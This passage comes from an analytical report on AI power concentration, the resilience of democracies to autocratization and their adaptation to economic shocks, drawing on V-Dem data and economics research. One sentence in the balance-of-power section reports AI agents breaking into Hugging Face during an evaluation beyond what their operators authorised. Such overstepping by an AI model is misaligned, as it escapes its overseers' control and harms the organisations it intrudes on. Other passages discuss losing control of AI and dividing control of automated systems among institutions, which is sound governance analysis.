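Actors would not fail independently if they all used copies of the same model with the same hidden fault. The yearly chance of any catastrophe would then be only 0.2% however many actors there were, but if one actor failed, all of them would. With 500 actors, the average would still be one catastrophe per year, the same as if they failed independently. Actors could also provoke each other, for example if one country's AI attack led another to retaliate.

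Actors are also unlikely to have equal access. If 5 have the best systems and the other 495 have older, much less dangerous ones, the yearly risk is about 6% instead of 63%. But the leading few might be more dangerous than assumed in the first row of the table. If a race between 5 actors raised each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.2% to 5%, their combined yearly risk would be about 23%.

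Defences matter most. If they stop 99% of catastrophes, 500 actors are roughly no more dangerous than 5 without defences. Supporters of d/acc would need defences about this effective against the worst uses of AI, which would be harder to achieve for some threats than others. Companies can often repair a software flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

### Races and agreements

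Having more developers can also speed up the race. Forethought warns that each may neglect safety because it fears losing to the others, and that none may be willing to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research would be most valuable. Regulation could slow the race if all the developers were subject to the same government, but many would not be.

Agreements also tend to be harder to reach when more parties take part. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example from trade. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay.

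*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the number of capable actors small without letting any one of them gain dominance. Great powers would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Tight security for chips and model weights would keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists.

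Deterrence by sabotage could be less stable than nuclear deterrence. According to Bostrom, strategists generally believe that the Cold War became safer in the 1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, particularly on submarines. Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, so it would fail if one country hid or hardened its data centres. Each side would also have to judge correctly how close its rival was to dominance, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

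### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom requires a balance between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and resist. They trace how both have changed over countries' histories. A state that is much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses its people, while one too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where the state and society each grow strong enough to keep up with the other.

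Bullock and colleagues use this framework to examine what AGI could do to free societies. They believe the corridor is narrow because both sides constantly try to gain power, and because new technology can upset the balance before institutions adapt. The right balance also differs between countries, so a country cannot simply copy another's constitution.

AI could push a country towards despotism by making laws much cheaper to enforce. In 2022, American regulators recalled Tesla software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. Police officers overlook most such offences, but a government using AI to monitor every camera could punish them all. Replacing officials with AI would push in the same direction by leaving more decisions to a few people.

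The opposite danger arises if private groups adopt AI faster than the government does. Criminals could use it to design financial arrangements too complex for investigators to understand, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than officials could follow. Governments may also struggle to use the AI they have. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a tax department whose model flagged fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

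Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which danger is more likely, and their framework does not fit AI companies well. A company is part of society in that it is not the state, but if one company could dictate to both voters and ministers, its strength would not protect anyone's freedom. Power therefore needs to be spread within society as well as balanced between society and the state.

### Does centralisation cause fragmentation?

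In Acemoglu and Robinson's framework, centralisation pushes a country towards despotism and away from an absent state. Anyone who claims that centralisation causes fragmentation therefore needs to explain how a strong centre would lose control, or provoke others it could not control, perhaps through exclusion, rival blocs or revolt.

A central authority might exclude people it does not trust. Cihon and colleagues expect many countries to refuse to join an international AI body with strict rules. The countries left outside would have reason to build or steal AI of their own, without any common rules.

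China might also respond to a Western merger with one of its own. Forethought thinks it might try harder to steal American models as well, or even blockade Taiwan. But two rival blocs would not necessarily fragment the world. The United States and the Soviet Union kept order within their own blocs and negotiated arms treaties, even as their arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads. Rivalry between AI blocs would cause fragmentation only if they fought or could not reach similar agreements.

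The evidence on revolt is mixed. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used AI models to score the power of the state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade. By these scores, the revolutions in China in 1949 and Iran in 1979 ended with a dominant state, because the new governments demobilised the people who had brought them to power. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, years of war followed the fall of the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko in 1997.

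The scores are weak evidence. For most countries, Songhori found almost no correlation between decade-to-decade changes in the state power scores and changes in an expert index, though that index covers only control of territory. The description of Congo also places Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, although he did not seize full power until 1965.

AI might make a revolt harder to organise but leave a centralised state more open to attack from abroad. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments will become less secure in the long run, because hackers and AI agents can cross borders no matter how strong the security services are. An insecure government could still hold on to power, perhaps by becoming more repressive.

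Rival blocs are the most convincing of the three routes. A project that seems about to win but cannot yet stop its rivals gives them a strong reason to attack it. Once it has won, it may be able to suppress them. Centralisation is therefore more likely to cause fragmentation during the struggle for dominance than afterwards, when the greater danger is dystopia.

### One Western project or several?

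Merging Western AGI projects would be a large step towards centralisation. It would reduce racing between Western companies, though Forethought thinks the reduction could be small, because teams within the merged project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger.

If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a long enough lead over China to pause for safety work. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to stop it at the crucial moment.

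A single project might be easier to protect from thieves. Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 41%, so a single project is safer unless its own risk is higher than that. The single project's risk could be much higher than 10%, because its model would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects China to remain a capable and highly motivated thief, so merging the projects would probably do more to keep AI away from weaker groups than from China.

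The strongest argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power. A president can pay close attention to only a few AI projects, so several companies would probably remain more independent of the government than one. Forethought discusses safeguards that a single project could adopt, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or restricting its political lobbying. It considers them less robust than competition, because a government can reverse its own policy, whereas companies with rivals need to keep their customers.

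Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it calls its work a rough note and the overall effect very unclear. The answer also depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their AI. If each project had a substantial chance of building a system that nobody could control, extra projects would add to the danger, just as extra actors did in the earlier calculation.

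An international project could avoid some of these problems. If China took part, it would have less reason to race, and officials from several countries could watch for attempts to seize power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another unfinished note, includes a draft treaty for such a project. Governments would first have to agree on who controlled the project, which might take longer than building the AI.

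### A balance of power

Dean Ball argues for something between a single centre of power and as many as possible. He points out that America's founders expected ambitious people and institutions to restrain each other. The founders feared too much concentration but did not want to spread power as widely as possible.

Ball would apply the same idea to AI. He wants to prevent any company or small group of companies from controlling the economy, while also preventing malicious individuals from easily harming thousands of people. He favours broad freedom to use AI, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth, and would limit collective restrictions to a small class of serious risks. He thinks high-stakes actions by AI systems that affect other people's safety or property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should be able to use AI anonymously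 in many other settings.

Ball admits that his principles conflict. For example, a terrorist might use AI anonymously to prepare for months before doing anything that had to be traceable. He also warns that decentralisation does not solve every problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and built on each other's discoveries in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised.

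The essay does not specify how many developers a balanced system needs, and a count alone would be misleading because a balance of power requires actors who can survive without the strongest one's cooperation. Five companies that rent all their chips from one supplier may be less able to resist domination than three that own their data centres.

### Is harm worst at both extremes?

As more actors gain capable AI, it becomes less likely that one of them will dominate but more likely that one of them will cause a catastrophe. The table below combines the earlier 0.2% risk of catastrophe per actor with an invented yearly risk of domination, and treats the two harms as independent.

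| Capable actors | Risk of domination | Risk of either harm, no defences | Risk of either harm, defences stop 99% of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 63% | 1.1% |

Without defences, five actors is the safest number in the table, and one and 500 are both much worse. With good defences, 50 is the safest, and even 500 actors are far less dangerous than one. If defences stopped 99.9% of catastrophes, 500 would be the safest, and harm would rise steadily with concentration.

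While defences against the most destructive uses of AI remain poor, harm is probably greatest when AI capability is either very concentrated or very widely spread. Better defences would make wide dispersal safer, and harm would then come closer to rising steadily with concentration. A scenario model that assumed a steady rise from the start would make dispersal look safer than it is.

The safest degree of concentration also differs between uses of AI. Millions of people can have a model that drafts contracts or teaches mathematics without much risk of catastrophe, but a model that could help design a deadly pathogen would be dangerous even if only a few of its users were malicious. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own machines. Governments could control a dangerous step like DNA synthesis and still leave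 most AI widely available.

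## What makes a democracy survive an attempt to concentrate power?

A government strong enough to control dangerous uses of AI could also use that power against its critics. Democracies have faced attempts to concentrate power for more than a century, so researchers can count how many broke down and how many recovered, and identify what the survivors had in common. This record gives forecasters a starting point, although it comes from a time when rulers needed many people's help.

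### How researchers measure democracy

Most of the recent counts come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts answer questions about countries they know, such as how hard the government tries to censor the press, or whether the legislature would investigate officials who broke the law. Most questions use a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1, each with a margin of error.

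The Electoral Democracy Index covers the right to vote, the fairness of elections, the real power of elected officials, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, equality before the law, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the electoral index to decide which countries are autocratizing. A country meets the test if its score falls by more than 0.01 a year and by more than 0.1 in total within several years. For example, a country that falls from 0.80 to 0.76, then 0.72, then 0.68 meets the test because its total decline is 0.12.

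By this test, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025 and only 18 were becoming more democratic. The world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of people lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

The size of the global decline in democracy depends on whether one averages across countries or people. The average country is about as democratic as in 1995, and its score is 10% below its 2012 peak. The average person lives under a level of democracy last seen in 1978, 30% below the 2003 peak. The average across people has fallen much further because India, with almost 1.5 billion people, has become much less democratic. The average across countries is better for estimating how often democracies fail, because India is only one test of democratic institutions,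 however large its population.

### Has democracy really declined?

Experts may have become gloomier while the countries they rate stayed the same. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) therefore uses facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and finds little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng consider two explanations for why expert ratings differ from these objective indicators: the experts may be biased, and leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss.

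Researchers at V-Dem replied that the answer depends heavily on how one defines democracy, and they questioned whether objective indicators should be the standard for judging the experts. For example, a ruling party could win by the same margin as before because it remained popular or because it had taken over the television stations. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the available measures, describes a trade-off in which expert judgement leaves more room for bias, but objective data can miss important kinds of erosion that are hard to measure.

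One way to test expert scores for bias is to compare them directly with observable facts. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, maps such facts onto the scores. If a country's score fell while the facts stayed the same, the experts might have changed their standards, or they might have noticed something the facts don't cover.

In a commentary in *Democracy Report 2026*, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call some conclusions about the extent of democratic decline "overstated and lacking in nuance". They object that weighting by population gives a few large countries too much influence, and that the cut-offs between types of regime are arbitrary.

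It seems safe to conclude that democracy has stopped spreading and has declined seriously in some countries, but not that the world as a whole has returned to 1970s levels of democracy. Subtle erosion deserves particular attention in forecasts about AI, because a leader could use AI for propaganda or selective prosecution without cancelling an election. Objective indicators would probably be slow to register such methods.

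### Preventing a decline and surviving one

*How democracies prevail* (Boese-Schlosser, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) uses data since 1900 to study two stages of democratic resilience separately: avoiding a decline, and stopping one before democracy breaks down. Democracies have usually avoided decline, though less often since the end of the Cold War. Once a decline had begun, only about one in five democracies survived.

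Countries that are good at avoiding democratic decline are not necessarily good at surviving it. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues found that democracies were more resilient if their courts could constrain the executive and if their democratic institutions had been strong in the past. Richer democracies were more likely to avoid a decline, but no more likely than poorer ones to survive it once it had begun.

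Independent courts may be linked to democratic survival because judges protect democracy, but also because judges may keep their independence where no determined autocrat has come to power yet. Similarly, past experience of democracy may predict survival because whatever made a country democratic fifty years ago still protects it today. These findings help to predict which democracies will survive, but they are weaker evidence that a country could protect its democracy by reforming its courts.

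Neighbouring countries may also affect whether a democracy survives, but their influence is hard to separate from shared causes. In Eastern Europe, 11 countries, or 46% of the region, were autocratizing in 2025, a far higher share than in any other region. Governments there might be copying one another, or they might all be responding to the same war and Russian pressure.

Current declines seem somewhat less likely to end in autocracy than past ones. Of the 44 declining countries that Nord and colleagues list, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of these (54%) have already become autocracies. But eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only this year or last, so they have had little time to become autocracies. The 54% could also be too high, because the 15 include Indonesia and Mexico, which are close enough to the line that they might still be democracies.

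### How often democracies recover

A democracy that breaks down can recover. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a democratic turnaround, in which a decline leads directly into a recovery. This was later called a U-turn, a term that applies only if the recovery begins within five years of the end of the decline.

According to a V-Dem policy brief, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in breakdown followed by a U-turn. Most of these declines stopped within about five years. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the brief, adds that only 11% of declines stopped before democracy broke down. This is lower than Boese-Schlosser and colleagues' one in five, possibly because the two counts differ in how they treat declines that stall without a recovery.

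V-Dem reports that over the last 30 years, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns, and that these recoveries make up 42% of all declines in democracies. These figures imply that about 78% of declines led to breakdown (0.42 ÷ 0.54). Of every 100 declines, about 22 stopped before breakdown, 42 led to breakdown and then recovery, and 36 led to breakdown without recovery.

*Democracy Report 2026* gives a more hopeful recent reversal rate of roughly 70%. But that rate covers all declines, including those in countries that were already autocracies, and a reversal does not have to restore democracy. Benin counts as a reversal because its opposition returned to parliament in 2023, although it remains an autocracy. Thailand also counts, even though its Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the 2023 election.

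Many recoveries do not last. Zambia elected an opposition leader in 2021 and became a democracy again in 2022, but by 2025 the new government had restricted the press and other freedoms so much that V-Dem again classed the country as an autocracy. By one count, nearly 90% of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. Repressive laws can outlast the leaders who passed them, and Poland's government has struggled since 2023 to undo its predecessor's changes.

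A scenario model should therefore treat recovery as another stage with its own risk of failure. A country that alternates between democracy and autocracy is worse off than a stable democracy, but it has not reached a dystopian outcome, because its citizens have repeatedly removed their rulers.

### The risk for a rich, old democracy

The chance of surviving a decline is a poor guide to how often healthy democracies break down, because most do not decline in a given year. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues counted 59 declines since 1993, 36 of which led to breakdown. If there were about 85 democracies in an average year, 36 breakdowns over roughly 27 years is a yearly risk of about 1.6% per democracy.

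The political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued from historical data that democracies that are both rich and long-established very rarely break down. This group matters most for AI because it includes the United States and most other democracies that could plausibly host a frontier developer.

A small yearly risk of democratic breakdown can become substantial over a generation. If the yearly risk is *h*, the probability that a democracy survives 25 years is (1 − *h*)²⁵, so the probability of at least one breakdown is 1 − (1 − *h*)²⁵.

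| Yearly risk | Risk over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 1.6% | 33% |
| 2% | 40% |

A country that has begun to decline faces a much higher risk than before, and one that has been stable for decades probably faces a lower one. The formula is therefore only approximate, because it uses the same risk every year and does not adjust it after a year of survival.

Even a long record of stability leaves some doubt about the true risk of breakdown. Suppose 30 rich democracies each went 50 years without a breakdown, or 1,500 country-years in total. If each country's yearly risk were 0.2%, the chance of such a record would be about 5% (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). An analyst could be fairly confident that the risk had been below 0.2%, but could not easily tell 0.1% from 0.01%. The evidence would be weaker still if the countries had all been safe for the same reason, such as American military protection,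 because that reason could disappear for all of them at once.

Rich democracies can also decline a long way without breaking down. The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, the steepest fall in the country's history. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. In V-Dem's report, Nord and colleagues still class the country as a democracy. Experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score relies on the 2024 election, which the report describes as free and fair.

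This assessment depends on expert judgement, so Little and Meng's warning about bias applies to it. But if it is even roughly right, forecasters can't assume that the richest democracies are immune to the first stage. According to Boese-Schlosser and colleagues' results, wealth would not help much at the second stage.

### Do the old rates apply to AI?

Past rates come from attempts by leaders who depended on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI reduces that dependence, the yearly risk of breakdown could rise suddenly after decades of stability. A country with a yearly risk of 0.5% for ten years and 5% for the next fifteen would have about a 56% chance of breakdown over the 25 years, compared with 12% if the risk stayed at 0.5%. The 5% is an invented figure, and historical data could not confirm it in advance.

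AI could do even more damage by preventing recovery. If 54% of breakdowns are followed by a return to democracy, the 12% risk of breakdown over 25 years implies about a 5% chance of breakdown without recovery. If AI allowed new autocrats to block all but 10% of recoveries, that chance would rise to nearly 11%, even if breakdown itself became no more likely. Historical rates of breakdown would not reflect this increase, which accounts for about half of the higher figure.

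Speed matters for the same reason. Nord and colleagues report that most U-turns happen around the end of the first electoral cycle, before a leader can tilt the next election. Leaders have usually needed longer than that to concentrate power, but American democracy declined as much in 2025 as Hungary's did in more than four years under Viktor Orbán, and as India's under Narendra Modi and Turkey's under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did in about a decade. A leader who could use AI to draft decrees, screen officials for loyalty and plan legal strategy might finish concentrating power before voters got their first chance to object.

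Wealth may also protect democracy less if it comes from AI, because AI revenue, like oil revenue, could leave a government with little need for its citizens.

The historical rates are still a reasonable guide for the near future. No government can yet replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI, and a leader who tried would need several years and the help of many of the people he meant to replace. The rates will become less reliable as governments automate, so a forecaster could start from them and raise the estimated risk as armies and ministries hand over particular jobs to AI.

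### Safeguards that need many people

Nord and colleagues divide the safeguards against autocratization into "brakes", such as courts, legislatures and fair elections, and an "engine" of civil society, independent media, a united opposition and sustained peaceful protest. When considering AI, it is more useful to ask how many people must act for each safeguard to work.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | How AI could weaken it |
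|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Many workers in essential jobs | AI does the strikers' work |
| Refusal of orders | Enough soldiers or officials to stop a plan | AI carries out the order |
| Mass protest | Large crowds, and police who hesitate to attack them | Surveillance finds the organisers, and machines do not hesitate |
| Courts | A few judges, and whoever enforces their rulings | Systems obey the executive rather than the court |
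| Federalism | State governments with their own staff and money | States come to depend on systems that the central government runs |
| Divided control of AI | A few people or institutions with a veto | One leader appoints all of them or finds a way around them |

Sri Lanka shows how the first three can work together. After an economic crisis, mass protests and resignations across the government forced President Gotabaya Rajapaksa to resign and leave the country in 2022, which ended 20 years of rule by one family. The resignations hurt him partly because the government could not function without the people who left. If AI could have done their jobs, the resignations would still have embarrassed him, but he might have been able to stay.

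Protest is an unreliable safeguard even without AI. Demonstrations in Serbia began in 2024 after the roof of a newly renovated railway station collapsed, and they continued throughout 2025 without removing the president. In the United States, about 7 million people joined protests on a single day in October 2025. A government learns from protests this large how many voters it has lost, but they threaten its survival only if the protesters can win an election, stop the economy or persuade the security forces to change sides.

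AI might strengthen protest as well. Small groups could use it to translate appeals, document police violence or coordinate without a central office that the authorities could raid. This would help much more against human police than against an automated force, because better coordination makes it easier to gather a crowd that human officers are unwilling to attack.

Elections also depend on large numbers of people, but not on the value of their labour, so automation does not directly weaken them as it weakens strikes. Most of the current U-turns (reversals of democratic decline) that began in democracies followed an election, including those in Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Mauritius. But a defeated leader leaves office only if soldiers and officials expect to take orders from the winner. An automated army that obeyed him personally could let him ignore the result.

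### Safeguards that need few people

A handful of judges can strike down a decree, whether or not the population has any economic leverage. American courts have blocked many provisions of a 2025 presidential order that, among other things, required people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote. Federalism can check power with almost as few people. When the Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter records, 24 refused and the department sued them. The states could refuse because the Constitution puts them in charge of running elections.

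These safeguards are attractive in a world with advanced AI because they do not depend on millions of people being useful as workers, but a leader can defeat them by replacing or intimidating only a few people. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party used its control of Congress to replace judges on the highest court. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and Congress abolished presidential term limits the following year.

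Judges also rely on other people to enforce their rulings. A court that orders a prisoner's release needs a guard to open the door, and a leader who defies the court risks guards, police officers and officials siding with the judges. This risk is part of why leaders comply with rulings. If software controlled the doors and accepted commands only from the executive, judges could still order the release, but nobody could carry it out.

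South Korea's brief martial law in December 2024 shows how closely the two kinds of safeguard can depend on each other. The National Assembly could demand an end to martial law by a majority vote of its members, and it did so within hours. But the members first had to reach the chamber, while staff and protesters held up the soldiers sent to the building and many of the soldiers acted reluctantly. An automated unit might have sealed the building before the vote.

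Courts and legislatures now get much of their force from people's cooperation, and dividing control of AI among institutions could give them some of that force instead. Suppose an automated army can operate inside the country only if three of five institutions approve, and a would-be autocrat has a 20% chance of capturing each one independently. The chance of capturing at least three is about 6%, compared with 20% if one institution decides alone. But if the same party appoints the heads of all five, capturing the party may be enough, which would bring the risk back to about 20%.

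The software also has to enforce the arrangement. A leader could bypass the five institutions if his own engineers could change the army's instructions, or if one company could update them remotely. Courts and legislatures would therefore need their own experts to inspect the systems, and a way to stop the systems that the executive could not disable. They would have to win these powers while the government still needed people to build the army, because those people could refuse to build it until the powers were in place.

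## Do stronger democracies adapt better to technological and economic shocks?

A democracy that survives may still fail to help people who lose their jobs, so the resilience claim also needs evidence that democracies cope well with upheaval. No country has yet had an AI shock as large as forecasters describe, so the best evidence comes from threshing machines, oil crises, cheap imports, industrial robots and a pandemic.

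### What a society has to do to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm AI does without changing which AI systems exist or who can use them. By this definition, training bank staff to recognise the frauds a model makes possible is adaptation, but stopping the model's release is not. The paper describes harm as a chain in which someone uses AI dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can make the dangerous use harder (avoidance), block the initial harm (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

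Suppose criminals use AI to attempt 1,000 frauds a month, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each victim loses $5,000. Victims then lose $500,000 a month. Identity checks that prevent 400 attempts, warnings that halve the success rate and insurance that repays half of each loss would together reduce this to $75,000 (600 × 5% × $2,500). Each measure alone would cut the losses by at most half.

Somebody has to choose the measures and pay for them. Bernardi and colleagues describe a continuous cycle in which society assesses the risks, looks for responses, carries out the best ones and checks whether they work. In practice, governments have to notice harm, compensate the people who lose out, change rules and correct their own mistakes.

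There are good reasons to expect democracies to do these things well. Journalists can report harm that officials would rather hide, people who lose their jobs can vote, and a new government can drop its predecessor's policy without having to admit its own mistake. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) call democracy a social technology for deciding how to adapt to AI, because it can make decisions legitimate, prevent domination and draw on what many people know. But none of this shows that democracies actually do these things well. The people harmed may be a minority whom other voters don't want to pay to help, and democracies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

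### Growth collapses after 1975

More than 50 countries increased their income per person by at least 3% a year between 1960 and 1975, but only nine of them kept up that pace afterwards. Rodrik (1997), in *Globalization, Social Conflict and Economic Growth*, argued that the oil crisis and other shocks of the 1970s started fights over who would bear the losses. Growth collapsed where society was divided and had no accepted way to settle such fights. He summarised the idea in a formula:

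change in growth = −external shocks × (latent social conflict ÷ institutions of conflict management)

For example, on arbitrary scales, a shock of 2 and latent conflict of 3 reduce growth by 6 in a country whose institutions score 1, but by only 2 in a country whose institutions score 3.

Rodrik tested the formula on 92 countries by multiplying the size of each country's trade shocks by an index of ethnic and linguistic division and by the inverse of a democracy index. Growth fell by 1.2 percentage points more after 1975 in a country one standard deviation higher on this combined measure, once he allowed for region and earlier growth. Over 14 years, growth of 1.8% a year instead of 3% leaves people about 15% poorer. The size of the shock alone explained much less, and neither openness to trade nor government spending before the crisis added much to the explanation.

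Gaviria, Panizza and colleagues explain in *Political Institutions and Growth Collapses* how institutions could help countries adapt to shocks. Imagine that two groups share an income of 100 equally until a shock reduces it to 90. If they cooperate, each gets 45. If they fight, they waste another 10, and where institutions are weak, the winner takes 60 of the remaining 80. A group that believes it has a 70% chance of winning expects to get 48 from fighting (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20), so it fights. If both groups are this confident, they end up with an average of 40. But if courts and the legislature guarantee the loser 35, the winner gets only 45, and even a group certain of victory gains nothing by fighting.

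Windfalls can cause the same kind of conflict. Gaviria and colleagues mention Nigeria and Venezuela, where struggles over new wealth led to bad policies. Windfalls are probably the closer comparison for AI, which could make a country much richer while many of its people lose income.

However, Rodrik's results are less clearly about democracy than they seem. His combined measure multiplies three variables, so its success does not show how much the democracy index contributed. When he replaced that index with one for the quality of government, and ethnic division with income inequality, he still found a strong relationship, though the effect fell to 0.7 points. *Where Did All The Growth Go?* (1998), the working paper behind his best-known article on the subject, measures conflict management by democratic rights along with the quality of government, the rule of law and social safety nets.

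His three main examples do not favour democracy either. South Korea, then under authoritarian rule, suffered the largest shock, but its government devalued the currency and tightened monetary policy in 1980, and growth resumed after one bad year. Turkey's elected government borrowed abroad until lenders stopped lending. Military rule from 1980 to 1983 then made it easier to push the costs onto farmers and workers, which Rodrik blames for decades of instability. Brazil's generals governed until 1985 and did no better. Inflation rose from 50% a year to more than 2,000% by 1990, and an elected government stopped it with a new plan in 1994.

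Gaviria and colleagues also noted that Rodrik's index of government quality relied partly on subjective ratings and used data from the 1980s, so a country might have looked well governed because it had already recovered. They instead used a pre-crisis measure based on how far the legislature could block the executive, and found that countries with stronger limits on the executive recovered faster. This is better evidence for the resilience claim because such limits are a central part of democracy. It also goes against the common worry that checks and balances cause gridlock in a crisis.

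### Does democracy make countries richer?

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. It estimates that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. A country that grows richer has more money to compensate people who lose from technological change.

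Democracy's effect on income is hard to measure, mainly because countries often become democracies during economic slumps. Suppose a country's income falls from 100 to 90, it becomes a democracy, and its income returns to 100. Democracy seems to have raised income by 11% if we compare with the year before the change, but to have done nothing if we compare with the years before the slump. Acemoglu and colleagues think this may explain why earlier studies disagreed so much.

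They therefore used three methods. The first models how each country's income normally changes over time, and the second compares countries that became democracies with similar countries that did not. The third uses regional waves of democratization, such as the one in Latin America, to isolate political change that was not caused by a country's own economy. All three gave estimates of roughly 20 to 25%. The third estimate could still be wrong if a wave also affected economies in other ways, which the researchers tried to rule out by accounting for regional shocks and trade.

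These results show that democracy does not generally hold economies back, but they do not directly show whether stronger democracies adapt better. Acemoglu and colleagues classify each country as a democracy or not, so they cannot compare Denmark with a fragile new democracy. They also measure overall growth rather than recovery from shocks. Their evidence on how democracy raises income is weaker, but it points to more investment, better schools and health care, economic reform and less unrest. If AI reduced the economic value of educated workers, the benefit from better schools could shrink.

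### How shocks strain democracies

Economic shocks can also damage the politics that a democracy needs in order to respond. Between 2000 and 2010, China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% to 15.1%, and many American factory towns lost jobs. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared congressional districts by how much Chinese competition their local industries faced. To separate the effect of imports from that of changes in American demand, it used only the import growth that came from China's rising ability to export.

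Autor and colleagues compared a district more exposed than three quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the heavily exposed district. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 23 points. The Republican share of the vote hardly changed overall, perhaps because the party gained most in close races. The winners were mainly conservative Republicans rather than moderates, and donations rose from committed liberals and conservatives but not from centrists. The researchers call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive."

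Electing a different party is a normal part of democracy, and turnout rose by 2.6 points more in the heavily exposed district, so voters had noticed something was wrong. But polarization makes it harder to pass laws that would help them. Autor and colleagues also discuss a theory that economic losses can lead voters to identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group. Such voters want protection from imports but demand less redistribution. If the theory is right, people who lose work to AI might not vote for the compensation they need.

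Automation has had similar effects in Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Their earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. It used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of technology from local conditions.

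According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, the researchers describe automation as one of many causes of radical-right success. Stanig suspects the backlash turned to the right partly because trade unions had declined. A society with strong unions might therefore respond to the same automation by demanding better pay and benefits.

Governments should also find it easier to compensate people for losses from robots than for losses from imports. Colantone told Bocconi University that cheap imports ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and produce money that governments could redistribute. AI would probably resemble robots in this respect if its profits stay where the government can tax them.

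A government can also withdraw compensation. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the economist Thiemo Fetzer studied the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. He compared areas that lost more with areas that lost less, and followed individuals before and after particular reforms affected them. Greater exposure to the cuts increased support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. Fetzer concludes that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without austerity. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, so a swing of two points would have been enough. His conclusion about the referendum is less certain than his finding about party support, because it relies on translating support for one party into referendum votes.

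Many of the places that lost most from Britain's welfare cuts had already lost industries, so the welfare state had been softening an older economic shock. Britain's experience suggests that a democracy's response to AI will depend heavily on whether it keeps paying compensation beyond the first few years. An elected government made the cuts, so democracy does not guarantee that compensation will continue.

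### Threshing machines and the Reform Act

In England in the early 1830s, a new machine contributed to unrest, and the unrest contributed to political reform.

1. Threshing grain by hand gave farm labourers much of their winter work. Threshing machines took it away.
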